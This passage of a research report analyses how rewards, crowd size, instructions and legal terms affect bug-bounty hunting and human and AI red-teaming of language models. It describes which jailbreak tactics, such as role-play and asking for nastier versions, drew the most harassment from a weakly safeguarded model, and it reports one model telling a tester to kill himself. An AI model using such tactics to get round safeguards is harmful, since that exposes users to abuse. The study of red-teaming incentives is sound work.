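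Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 is only slightly above this range, so the two studies largely agree about total findings. The HackerOne figure appears to conflict only with Google's result for serious flaws. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, and the most likely explanation seems to be that most HackerOne reports were routine, so a strong response among the few people looking for serious flaws would hardly affect their estimate.

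Their method may also have missed some of the effect of rewards. A company may raise its rewards because it is receiving few reports, which would make high rewards look ineffective. To deal with such problems, Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, which isolate changes that come from outside the relationship being studied. For example, major public data breaches may lead companies to start bounties for reasons unrelated to how many reports existing programmes receive. Sridhar and Ng also used earlier values of some variables as instruments. These are less convincing, since a product with many flaws last month probably still has many this month.

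They also lacked data on scope, meaning how much of a company's software people could test. A company that widens its scope and raises its rewards in the same month will receive more reports for both reasons. Leaving out scope would then make the elasticity look too high, so the missing data can't explain why the estimate is low. Their model accounts for only about 40% of the variation in reports.

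The size of the reward change could also matter. Google's increase was large, public and the first in a decade, while testers may not notice a difference of a few hundred dollars between two HackerOne programmes. This explanation would fit the strong response at the top of Google's reward scale, but not the weak response in total findings.

The low elasticity is more surprising because programmes compete for testers. People on HackerOne can switch easily, so a programme that pays more should draw reports away from others, even if higher pay doesn't make anyone work longer. The low elasticity suggests that many testers choose programmes for reasons other than pay, or that they can't easily compare what they would earn on each.

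In regressions on HackerOne data, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* finds no relationship between rewards and the number of reports once the model allows for fixed differences between programmes. Without that adjustment, programmes paying twice as much per bug received about 11 or 12 more reports a month. This simpler comparison can mislead because companies that pay well often have popular and complicated products, which would attract more reports at any price.

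### What more researchers add

The same paper contains the most direct estimate of how findings grow with crowd size. It covers 35 public HackerOne programmes from December 2013 to February 2016. The number of bugs found in a programme is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers therefore finds about 2.14 times as many bugs, so there is no sign that researchers crowd each other out.

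That result is weaker evidence for recruitment than it looks. The data consist of rewards that programmes paid, so the researchers counted appear to be people who had already found something. Each one adds at least one bug to the total, which makes a nearly proportional relationship between researchers and bugs almost automatic. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs a programme would gain by inviting 100 more people, most of whom might find nothing. Causation may also run the other way, since a product with many flaws gives more people a chance to earn a reward.

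The paper's evidence on individual researchers is more useful. The frequency of researchers reaching their kth finding in one programme is proportional to k^−1.85, while their total rewards grow only as k^1.40. The paper multiplies the two to measure expected payoff, which is therefore proportional to k^−0.45. At the tenth finding, it is about 35% of its value at the first.

To keep a researcher's expected payoff from falling, a programme would have to let their total rewards grow as k^1.85, where k is the number of findings. After ten findings, the researcher would have earned about 71 times the first reward, compared with about 25 times at the rates in the data. Keeping the same people searching can therefore become expensive. If researchers instead spread their work over many programmes, their expected payoff rises slowly, reaching about one and a half times its starting value by the tenth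 finding.

The paper takes this as a reason to recruit new people rather than concentrate on keeping those who have done well. Each researcher finds the flaws that their particular skills reveal, and then runs out. The Google records suggest otherwise for serious flaws, since veterans found many more of them once the rewards were high enough. The two results can both hold if veterans run out of easy flaws but haven't yet tried to find harder ones.

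Findings also decline as a programme ages. Across the 35 programmes, weekly discoveries were roughly proportional to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme received about 40% as many in its tenth week as in its first. The paper recommends concentrating effort around launches and major software releases, for instance by raising rewards temporarily. A new AI model may offer a similar opportunity, because testers haven't yet tried their usual methods on it.

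New programmes may also draw researchers away from existing ones. In the paper's basic model, each programme launched in a given month is associated with 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. The effect is smaller for older programmes, perhaps because their most mobile researchers have already left.

Later work with HackerOne data gives mixed support. One version of a study by Sridhar and Ng found that new programmes had no significant effect on reports to existing ones, while another, deposited at Stanford as *Hacking for Good*, found a reduction. In the first version, Sridhar and Ng argue that the earlier result could reflect reverse causation, if companies start bounties because they see existing ones receiving many reports. But that would make new programmes coincide with more reports to existing ones, so it can't explain a negative effect.

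The journal article concludes that older programmes receive fewer valid reports, but the Stanford version doesn't confirm this. Both versions give an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so that estimate seems less sensitive to the choice of model.

### Opening a private programme to everyone

An organiser can suddenly enlarge its crowd by opening an invitation-only programme to the public. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, studied this change on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, using data on more than 480,000 submissions from 2012 to mid-2021.

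The first comparison was between programmes that were always public and those that were always private. The last two rows of the table show the average researcher's record when they first submitted to a programme.

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programmes | 180 | 2,197 |
| Share of all submissions | 50% | 50% |
| Share of distinct flaws | 41% | 59% |
| Share of distinct high-priority flaws | 34% | 66% |
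| Flaws the researcher had already found | 11 | 97 |
| Money the researcher had already earned | $1,480 | $27,908 |

Zrahia and colleagues conclude that private programmes perform better than public ones. The odds that a submission described a new flaw were 1.8 times as high in private programmes, and the odds that reviewers would reject it were a third lower.

That is true per submission, but the reverse is true per programme. The same figures imply that the average public programme received 12 times as many submissions as the average private one, nearly nine times as many distinct flaws and six times as many high-priority ones. Public programmes also tend to run for longer and may belong to larger companies, so openness doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who can handle the triage may get a greater number of serious flaws from a large crowd of mixed ability than from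 a small expert one.

The 86 programmes that switched from private to public give better evidence, because each can be compared with its own past. Zrahia and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method, which measures how these programmes changed relative to those that stayed private over the same period. Opening a programme brought in the following each week, on average:

- 23 more submissions
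- 10 more first-time participants
- 6 more distinct flaws
- 7 more duplicates

Reviewers must have rejected most of the remaining nine or ten extra submissions, so an organiser had to review about four more reports for each additional flaw.

These figures allow a rough comparison with higher rewards. At HackerOne's median reward and estimated elasticity, raising rewards costs $4,000 to $8,000 per additional valid report, on top of the reward itself. Opening a programme would cost as much only if reviewing each report cost over $1,000. The comparison combines two platforms and ignores severity, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a larger crowd is usually the cheaper way to find more ordinary flaws.

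The surge in activity around the switch began to fade after three or four weeks, and the programmes then returned to their earlier downward trend. Their activity declined faster than that of programmes that had been public from the start, but remained higher than that of programmes that stayed private.

Private programmes that waited longer to open to the public gained more from doing so, with each additional year adding about 2.3 distinct flaws a week to the benefit. Zrahia and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a private programme, when skilled researchers can find the obvious flaws with little waste, and opening it once activity declines. Only eight programmes waited more than two years, so there is little evidence for a long delay.

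Organisers also chose when to open their programmes. Some may have done so as they released a new product, widened the scope or raised rewards, any of which would have attracted more reports. The researchers found no significant difference in trends before opening between the programmes that opened and those that stayed private. This helps to rule out differences that had built up over time, but not a change that an organiser made in the week the programme opened.

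Growth in the number of researchers on a platform seems to be less useful than opening a programme. The 2025 paper cites Zrahia's earlier work with other colleagues on Bugcrowd during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that the number of researchers was growing and competition between them was getting stronger. In the newer data, private programmes received slightly more duplicates with each calendar year, but no more distinct flaws. The increase in duplicates is only weakly significant, but the search models would predict it if the newcomers had much the same skills as the people already searching.

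The benefit of recruiting more people also depends heavily on who they are. Of the 31,754 people who had ever submitted a report on Bugcrowd, 17.5% had earned any money, partly because about half the programmes don't pay. The top 100 earned 44% of all rewards. If recruiting each person costs $200, as in the earlier examples, an organiser drawing at random from this population would spend about $1,100 for each person who ever earns a reward, and far more for each one in the top 100.

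Those top researchers send about a fifth of their submissions to public programmes, so opening a programme can attract skilled people the organiser didn't invite. Higher rewards for serious flaws could give them another reason to take part.

### Searches and flaws that leave no record

All these records begin when someone submits a report, so they omit people who searched and found nothing. Researchers therefore can't tell how many people searched or how likely each was to succeed. Ten people who each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw produce one finding on average, and so do a hundred people who each have a 1% chance. The search models lead to different advice in these two cases, because crowding out is more of a concern when each searcher is likely to succeed.

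Bounty records also leave out flaws that nobody finds. Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws Google's software contained, a number that changes as engineers add new code. If reports decline, the software may have become safer or people may have stopped looking. The Bugcrowd programmes that opened to the public suggest that people looking less is often at least part of the reason. Their findings had been declining while they were private, yet a larger crowd soon found several more flaws a week. For an AI developer, a lack of reports from a private bounty is therefore not good evidence that few flaws remain.

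The records also can't fully separate the effects of pay and crowd size. Google's higher rewards attracted skilled newcomers, so some of the measured effect of higher pay comes from recruitment. HackerOne programmes tend to pay more as they age, but at the same time the easy flaws run out and researchers move elsewhere. Changing rewards or admissions at random would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but none of these organisations did so.

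People did nearly all the searching in these studies. The samples end in 2016, 2020, 2021 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues ended theirs in December 2024 partly to avoid the spread of AI tools. Those tools reduce the effort of searching, and early signs suggest this affects participation differently from higher pay. The number of newcomers to Google's programmes stayed flat in the six months after rewards rose, but grew in 2025, as did the number who found a valid flaw. Some of that growth could be a delayed response to the higher rewards. If easier searching was the main cause, giving testers better tools may increase the number of active testers more than raising rewards does.

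## Experiments on how testers respond to pay and instructions

Unlike bounty records, an experiment can isolate the effect of pay by randomly offering similar people different terms. Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter ran two such experiments, in which 1,075 online workers tried to make a language model produce harassing text. Everyone could earn a bonus for eliciting harassment, but for about half, the bonus also depended on how much their results differed from what others had found, to stop testers from duplicating each other's work.

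The three economists registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They first described the results in an unfinished draft, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. A chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, Walter (2026), *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, gives the complete analysis and is the better source where the two disagree.

### Paying for harm and novelty

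The first experiment, in April 2025, had 521 participants, and the second, in July, had 554. All were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They attacked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model the researchers chose for its loose safeguards. Each participant had three chats with it and could try any tactic.

OpenAI's moderation software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program scored each reply's novelty, from near 0 for a near-copy to near 1 for an unrelated reply. It converted the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance to the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group. The comparison left out replies from the current chat, so participants could refine an attack without lowering their novelty score.

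The harm-only group saw the harassment score and earned a bonus for the best reply in each chat. With B as the full bonus, the payment was:

**Harm-only bonus = B × harassment**

The other group saw both scores. Its terms changed between the experiments:

**April novelty bonus = B × harassment × novelty**

**July novelty bonus = B × harassment × (1 + novelty)**

For the same reply, the novelty-paid group could earn at most as much as the harm-only group in April, and at least as much in July. If paying for novelty had the same effect both times, a difference in the level of pay would be unlikely to explain it.

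The table gives average results. For each chat, the researchers took the reply with the highest combined score, which is harassment multiplied by novelty.

| | April: harm only | April: harm and novelty | July: harm only | July: harm and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 248 | 273 | 287 | 267 |
| Harassment | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
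| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages per chat | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Words per chat | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |

Paying for novelty barely changed novelty, but it reduced harassment by 28% in April and 22% in July. The combined score, which the bonus was supposed to raise, fell by about a fifth each time. Walter treats both falls as statistically significant. Two-sided tests give p-values of 0.050 and 0.074, which are borderline individually, but the combined p-value is about 0.01.

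Novel replies are harder to write once a group has produced many. Among the last 15% of replies, the novelty-paid group's combined score was 63% lower than the harm-only group's in April and 21% lower in July, although the July gap could easily be due to chance.

### Why the novelty bonus backfired

A sensible tester might accept a less harassing reply in exchange for a more novel one if the trade raised the combined score. In April, the novelty-paid group earned money for that score but did worse on it than people who couldn't see it. Its members would have earned about 28% more if they had matched the harm-only group's results.

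The novelty-paid group sent 9% fewer messages in April (the 2025 draft reports no significant difference), so less effort may explain part of the April result. But in July the two groups sent about the same number, and the combined score still fell.

Walter's explanation is that participants couldn't pursue two goals well at once. The evidence is their tactics, which an AI model classified from the chats. In April, when participants tried to get the model to promote violence, the harassment tactic averaged 0.35 in the harm-only group and 0.23 in the novelty-paid group. Other tactics showed similar gaps, and the novelty-paid group tried slightly fewer tactics per chat.

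The novelty score was also a poor guide. It showed participants how unusual a reply was but not which areas nobody had explored. It measured differences in subject matter, not in how an attack worked. Someone who used one jailbreak to make the model insult a politician and then a footballer could score well for novelty, while someone who used two different jailbreaks to get the same insult would not. A developer trying to fix flaws would usually care more about the two different jailbreaks.

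Walter suggests paying for novelty only when a reply is harmful enough. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, novelty was about 5% higher in April and 4% higher in July for the group paid for novelty. The draft reports higher novelty at every cut-off tested, but the dissertation finds no clear difference in the April results at the highest cut-off, 0.75.

This is weak support for the proposal because it compares the average quality of each group's successes and doesn't account for how many each group had. In July, the successes of the group paid for novelty were also less severe. Neither experiment tested a bonus with a minimum harm score, and such a bonus might still confuse people who struggle to produce anything harmful.

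### What the experiments suggest about the level of pay

The draft reports that novelty pay was more efficient in April. The novelty-paid group earned about 0.072B per chat, compared with at least 0.223B in the harm-only group. It produced 78% of the combined score for less than a third of the bonus money. In July, the novelty-paid group cost about 10% more than the harm-only group and produced 19% less.

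Walter concludes that the April gain was an artefact of the payment formula. Multiplying by novelty cut everyone's bonus, and the workers kept working anyway. An organiser might have saved as much by offering a smaller bonus for harassment.

Higher pay may have led testers to write more without eliciting much more harassment, judging by a comparison of the two experiments. At typical levels of novelty, the novelty-paid group earned more than three times as much for the same harassment under the July formula as under the April one. This group wrote 35% more words per chat in July than in April, while the harm-only group, whose terms stayed the same, wrote 5% more. Harassment rose by 17% in the novelty-paid group and 8% in the harm-only group. The comparison is only suggestive, because the July formula also changed the balance between harm and novelty, and the two experiments used different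 people.

Lack of skill could explain a weak response. Participants who earned more than the median produced nearly all of the combined score in both groups. That comparison exaggerates differences in skill, because it sorts people by the results it then compares, and luck can strongly affect results over only three chats. Participants' choice of tactics is better evidence for this explanation. They most often used hate speech and insults, which rarely worked well. Asking the model to play a role produced much more harassment, with an average score of 0.52 in the April harm-only group.

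Asking for more examples or a nastier version did even better, at 0.55. But people may try this mainly after the model has started to comply, so the tactic may be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

### Instructions as a cheaper way to improve results

If testers lack knowledge more than motivation, better instructions could help at almost no cost. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published works on AI red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. It found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length, examples, definitions of harm and time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

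Incentives for human testers ranged from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. The review lists 12 of the 38 human exercises as offering money and two as offering other incentives. Of the 19 exercises it classifies by size, 15 had fewer than 100 testers. The review classifies too few exercises by incentive or size to show whether testers find more flaws when they are paid more or work in larger teams.

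Feffer and colleagues then tested instructions in simulations, using AI agents instead of human participants. They took five sets of instructions written for people and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 prompts, refined them automatically and tried them on five models, including the one from the novelty experiments. Another AI model judged whether each attack worked. Technical failures reduced the number of attacks from 22,500 to 20,812.

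| Feature of the instructions | Share of AI agents' attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names a broad type of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| Doesn't define harm | 18.7% |

Examples appear to make the largest difference, but the researchers didn't add or remove them. The five original texts already differed in whether they had examples, so any other difference between them could explain the gap. The same problem affects definitions. The length of the rewritten instructions also varied, and the researchers didn't assign it.

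The researchers did control how detailed the instructions were. The effect depended on the subject, and more specific instructions worked less well for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. On the largest target model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% when they named a specific harm, such as making ricin. A developer worried about toxins may still want specific instructions, because an attacker whose instructions mention only physical harm can succeed with something much easier and less dangerous.

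These results apply most directly to programmes that use AI attackers, and the effects were similar with a more capable model as the attacker. The results are weaker evidence about people, who may get bored or misunderstand the task. Human testers also decide whether to take part, which the AI agents never had to do.

### How excess entry would change the case for recruitment

The novelty experiments also can't show how people decide whether to enter, because everyone in them had already joined a study with a guaranteed fee. The search models assume that people judge their chances correctly. If people enter more often than these models predict, recruitment could be worth much more.

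Suppose testers overestimate their chance of winning by a factor b. Someone at the participation threshold then satisfies:

**c∗ = b × V × probability of discovery / expected number of searchers**

The same people would search if they judged their chances correctly and the prize were bV, but the organiser pays only V. People may instead ignore how many rivals they have. Crowding out then disappears, because each person is as willing to search in a large crowd as in a small one.

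The table shows both cases for the earlier example, which has a $25,000 prize, search costs from $6,250 to $31,250, and a find rate of 1/2. In the last column, people behave as if only ten had been invited.

| People invited | Correct beliefs | Overestimate their chances by half | Ignore added rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 69% | 48% |
| 100 | 74% | 90% | 99.9% |

The break-even cost of recruiting each of the 90 extra people rises from $145 to about $255 if people overestimate their chances by half. It rises to about $3,000 if they ignore the added rivals. The designer therefore needs to know both whether people enter too often and why.

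An organiser may not be able to rely on testers' overconfidence for long. Someone who overestimates their chances by half and only just decides to enter wins back only two-thirds of their costs on average, so people who track their earnings may leave. The extra entrants may also be less skilled than the model assumes, in which case they would add more to the triage workload than to discovery.

Researchers can't easily tell from bounty records whether too many people take part, because the many who never earn anything may be searching for enjoyment or reputation rather than misjudging their chances of being paid. An experiment would have to measure these motives to distinguish between the two explanations.

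### From paid novices to experts

The novelty experiments are a poor guide to how much harder experts would work for higher pay. Participants typically spent about 35 minutes on the task and earned only a few pounds. They saw a score immediately after every message, so they could tell when they were making partial progress. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak may work for weeks against strong safeguards, with little sign of progress until an attack succeeds.

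Experts probably respond more strongly to large rewards, as Google's veteran testers did, because they know how to use the extra time. The weak response of online workers is consistent with this, since novices can't quickly gain an expert's skills, even for more money.

Experts may also handle two goals better than novices, so the novelty bonus might not reduce their success. But they would still need to know which areas others had covered, and they couldn't learn that from a score for unusual subject matter. An organiser could instead divide the work among the experts or, if it is safe, publish a list of known attacks.

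The unequal results seem more likely to carry over. If many novices struggled against a model with loose safeguards, recruiting more of them to look for a serious flaw would probably achieve little. Random recruitment might still help a developer that wants to know what ordinary users can make a model do.

### Varying crowd size and prize together

Neither study varied the number of rivals or let people choose whether to enter after seeing the prize. An experiment that did both could directly compare spending a budget on more testers with spending it on higher pay for findings.

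The organiser could assign people at random to groups of 10 or 40 and offer each group a prize of either $500 or $2,000. Everyone would know their group's size and prize, then choose between searching for a planted flaw and doing another task for a known payment. The organiser would vary that payment to find out how much people need to be paid to give up searching. The organiser would also record how long each person searched and who found the flaw, and ask entrants to estimate their chance of winning.

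With these records, researchers could separate effects that bounty data mix together. If larger groups discouraged people from starting, the share who entered would fall, as the Crowdsearch model predicts. If rivals mainly reduced effort, people would enter but stop sooner, as in the contest models. If people ignored their rivals, neither the share who entered nor how long they worked would change much.

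The experiment would need many groups, because each group provides only one data point, whether anyone in it found the flaw. Suppose a larger crowd or prize raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the organiser would need about 116 groups, split equally between the four combinations of size and prize. That means 2,900 people and at most $145,000 in prizes, plus payments for the other task. Testing whether a larger prize works better in small groups than in large ones would take considerably more groups.

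A version with experts could use groups of two and eight, which would require 580 places. The same expert could fill several places by searching for a different flaw in each. Prizes would have to be much larger to justify serious work, but the organiser could also learn which experts are worth inviting to its real programme.

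## What testers say about their costs, skills and motives

Bounty records show who reported a flaw and what they earned, but not why they searched or what it cost them. The search models depend heavily on those costs, and most of all on whether some people would search without pay. Several groups of researchers have asked testers directly about their motives and costs.

### What bug hunters value

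For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their participation, had 159 rate the 54 factors on the resulting list, and interviewed 24. The researchers probably found most of the 159 through public bug reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd from early 2020. The 159 were mainly men under 30, and more than half spent ten hours a week or less on bounties. Of the 115 who gave their yearly bounty income, 33 earned less than $1,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more.

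The researchers converted the ratings into "worth" scores, which add up to 1 within each list. The scores give the chance that a respondent puts one factor above another:

**Chance of preferring A to B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)**

The table shows all ten benefits and the ten highest-rated of the sixteen challenges.

| Benefit | Worth | Challenge | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing responses | 0.130 |
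| Learning | 0.170 | Unwelcome decisions, such as a lower reward than expected | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | Poor support from the platform | 0.079 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | Duplicates | 0.078 |
| Career | 0.091 | Targets outside their expertise | 0.068 |
| Community | 0.071 | Targets that are too secure | 0.064 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | Stress and uncertainty | 0.062 |
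| Reputation | 0.048 | Menial work | 0.050 |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | Boredom | 0.050 |

Akgul and colleagues estimate that a respondent would put money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time. In a Bugcrowd survey, by contrast, nearly 3,500 researchers on the platform put flexible hours and better skills ahead of money, according to Route Fifty's *What drives white-hat hackers?* (2020). Akgul and colleagues' ranking is probably more reliable, because they warn that platforms' surveys seem to serve as marketing and that nobody has verified them independently.

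Money's rank as the top motive is still hard to reconcile with the bounty records, in which higher rewards brought in few extra reports. One possible explanation is that people want to be paid but don't care much whether they get $800 or $1,000. The sample may also lean towards committed hunters, whom Wang and colleagues expect to compare what companies pay. People may also not act on the motives they report, including the eight of the 24 interviewees who said that other motives mattered more to them than money.

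Scope mattered more to hunters choosing between programmes (a worth of 0.156) than the expected reward did (0.120). Fifteen interviewees preferred a wide scope, mostly because it gave them more places to find a bug, and 15 preferred technology they already knew. Both preferences fit the search models, in which doubling the find rate benefits a lone searcher as much as doubling the prize. An AI developer could therefore attract testers by accepting reports of more kinds of failure, although it would have more reports to review.

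The interviews also help explain why a higher top reward attracts only some bug hunters. Three who specialised in severe bugs cared about the largest rewards. Three others looked at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they didn't expect to find anything more severe.

Reputation may matter more than its low score suggests. Nine interviewees said programmes don't take hunters with little reputation seriously, and five said a good reputation brought them private invitations. Hunters may value it mainly as a way to get paid work. Beginners are at a disadvantage because they need a reputation to have their reports read fairly, but must submit valid reports to build one.

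### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

Most testers did this work in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described falling into a trance of trial and error for an hour or two without meaning to start. Many were also worried about the technology, and one wanted the public to see how easily a clever opponent could break a model's safeguards. Pay mattered to those on professional red teams, and others hoped to be paid eventually. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," one said. Many mentioned social credit, which could be considerable.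 One participant's joke with ChatGPT reached about 100,000 people on Twitter.

These people come close to the zero-cost testers of the search models, but the study was likely to find people like them. Few paid programmes existed at the time to attract people who wanted money, and the researchers first approached those who were most active in public discussions. The attacks were also short, taking between 15 minutes and an afternoon by most non-professionals' estimates. Someone may gladly spend an evening on a weakly defended chatbot and still want payment for three weeks of work on a universal jailbreak. Their search cost would then be negative for the first few hours and positive after that.

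Motives seem to have become more professional since then. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study red-teaming. Some became interested through competitions, and others were responding to their organisations' demands. One tested models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act. But researchers are likely to have professional motives, so the contrast with the earlier group may exaggerate the change.

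### People the surveys miss

All these studies reached people who had already taken part. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to hunt bugs but couldn't. This is a serious gap for designers who want to recruit more testers, because new recruits would have to come from people who have not yet taken part.

*Vulnerability Discovery for All* (Fulton, Katcher and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what keeps people out of the field. It draws on interviews with 16 people from marginalised groups in the United States, Canada and Europe who had managed to enter it. Most had taught themselves outside working hours. Nearly all became much more active and confident after meeting a good mentor, but mentors were hard to find for people who didn't already work in security.

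Six hackers had trouble getting information from colleagues or other hackers, and eight described feeling like impostors. Eight reported sexism and three reported racism, directed at themselves or someone close to them. Three had chosen usernames that concealed their identity. An AI programme that checks identities and holds in-person events removes that protection, so the same rule can be much harder on some testers than on others. Letting testers use a pseudonym with everyone except the staff who verify them would be a cheap remedy.

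Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, who watched 37 beginners try to exploit 51 vulnerable programs for *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, note that beginners often struggle, become frustrated and quit. Language models are easier to start on because the attacker writes ordinary sentences. Inie and colleagues cite a user study of 92 people in which those without special training could jailbreak models, though people who rated their own knowledge highly tended to succeed more often. Recruiting more widely therefore faces fewer obstacles in AI than in software, at least for simple failures. How often testers find difficult ones probably still depends on their experience.

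Recruiters may also miss some testers by advertising for "bounty hunters". *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) found that people who reported bugs in one particular project thought of themselves as developers or security researchers, not bounty hunters. It advises organisers to consider how much effort they demand, especially from this group. Biologists and teachers who could test a model in their own field may not think of themselves as bounty hunters either.

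### What makes up a search cost

The search models reduce a tester's circumstances to one number, c. Written out, it is roughly:

**c = time + tools and access + learning + legal and account risk + secrecy + pursuing payment + distress − enjoyment − reputation and career gains**

Skill is a separate factor, which affects the find rate q. A tester who distrusts the organiser and doubts that the company will pay treats the promised prize V as a smaller sum.

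A higher prize compensates testers for these costs without removing any of them. Wider recruitment doesn't remove them either, but it may find people whose costs are already low. A change of rules can remove some of them, and the Crowdsearch model gives a way to value that. If a new rule lowers everyone's cost by d dollars, the same people will search at a threshold d dollars lower. Since the expected payout is the threshold multiplied by the expected number of searchers, the organiser gets the same probability of discovery and saves:

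**Saving in expected payout = d × expected number of searchers**

The earlier programme had 100 invitees, a $25,000 prize and search costs from $6,250 to $31,250. A rule change that cut every tester's cost by $1,250 would raise the probability of discovery from 74% to 83%. Raising the prize to about $30,300 would also achieve 83%, but the expected payout would be about $4,400 higher than with the rule change. The rule change is therefore the better choice if it costs the organiser less than $4,400. Many rule changes cost the organiser about the same however many people search, so they are most valuable in large programmes.

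None of the surveys measured what each remedy would cost, so the recommendations below are judgements.

| Part of the cost | Cheapest response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | Higher prize | No rule can remove the work itself |
| Menial tasks | Change of rules | The organiser can set up accounts once for everyone |
| Tools and model access | Change of rules | Access usually costs the developer less than it costs a tester |
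| Learning | Wider recruitment, aimed at people with the skills | A prize can't teach anyone quickly |
| Legal action and account suspension | Change of rules | The developer controls much of the risk |
| Secrecy agreements | Change of rules, then a higher prize | Some secrecy is necessary, and testers will want payment for it |
| Slow or disputed payment | Change of rules | A larger promise doesn't help people who distrust it |
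| Disturbing material | Change of rules | A larger prize encourages longer exposure |

Menial work can drive people away. One hunter stopped testing a social media site because its automated firewall kept blocking him. Others objected to connecting through an organiser's private network, which would let the company monitor their traffic. An AI developer can avoid much of this by giving testers ready-made accounts with enough free use to run their attacks.

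How easily testers can learn depends partly on what other programmes publish. Eighteen of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees learned from public bug reports, yet hunters gave little weight to whether a particular programme allowed disclosure (0.027). Each programme therefore gains little by publishing its own reports, although testers everywhere benefit. The incentive to publish is even weaker in AI, because a published jailbreak may keep working.

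### Secrecy, payment and distress

Bug hunters gave restrictive disclosure rules little weight among the challenges they face (a worth of 0.041). Secrecy may be a bigger problem for people who attack language models. The participants in the study by Inie and colleagues copied and improved each other's prompts, and even professional red teams built their tools from what people posted on Twitter. A confidentiality agreement cuts testers off from that exchange and takes away public credit.

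Confidentiality agreements ask people who are worried about AI to keep quiet about what worries them. Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, cites an investigation by the magazine CSO that accused commercial bounty platforms of silencing researchers. Telang and Hydari (2025), in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, argue that vendors' control over disclosure can delay patches and leave users uninformed. A tester who shares these concerns might refuse an agreement at any plausible price. Allowing testers to say publicly that they broke a model, without saying how, would let them keep some of the credit and give the public some warning.

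*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people without a track record could gain entry by showing their methods in a test environment. It would contain no sensitive information, so they wouldn't need to sign anything first.

Bug hunters rated unwelcome decisions about their reports as the second greatest challenge, after slow responses. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's decision on a report, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. One said that frustration made exploiting a bug more attractive.

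If a company pays for 95% of valid reports but testers believe it pays for 70%, they will search as if the prize were 70% of the sum promised. The company would have to raise the prize by 36% to make up for the mistrust. It could instead publish its payment record, if that is enough to convince testers. The same forum post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected findings, with reasons. It also criticises OpenAI for requiring an attack to work at least half the time, since one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

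Slow responses cost more to fix because faster ones usually require more staff. Akgul and colleagues suggest regular status updates as a cheaper substitute. Some hunters also felt better about an unpaid duplicate if the company added them to the original report, because they could then see that the earlier report was real.

The evidence on distress among testers is thin. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports from earlier work that harmful content and adversarial thinking can cause psychological harm and make testers less productive, but it doesn't estimate how often. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly described having fun, though they chose their own targets and could stop whenever they liked. Even so, when one of them described his problems to a counselling model he was testing, the model's reply suggested that he kill himself.

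A contracted tester who has to elicit abuse all day has less control. Letting testers decline topics and limiting their hours on the worst material should cost much less than losing people who have become good at the work.

### Legal protection

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules. Sixteen of the bug hunters interviewed thought programmes without one were risky, and six wouldn't consider joining them. Yet in the larger survey, legal threats ranked second to last among the challenges, with a worth of 0.028, probably because respondents mostly worked in programmes that already protected them. One interviewee didn't check for a safe harbour because he assumed every programme on HackerOne had one.

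AI testers can't assume they are protected from lawsuits. A company's promise not to sue covers people who follow its rules, but many companies' rules exclude jailbreaks, so someone who finds one may get neither a reward nor clear legal protection. A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill adds $1,000 to each tester's expected cost, and the total grows with the number of testers. A company that never intended to sue gives up very little by promising not to.

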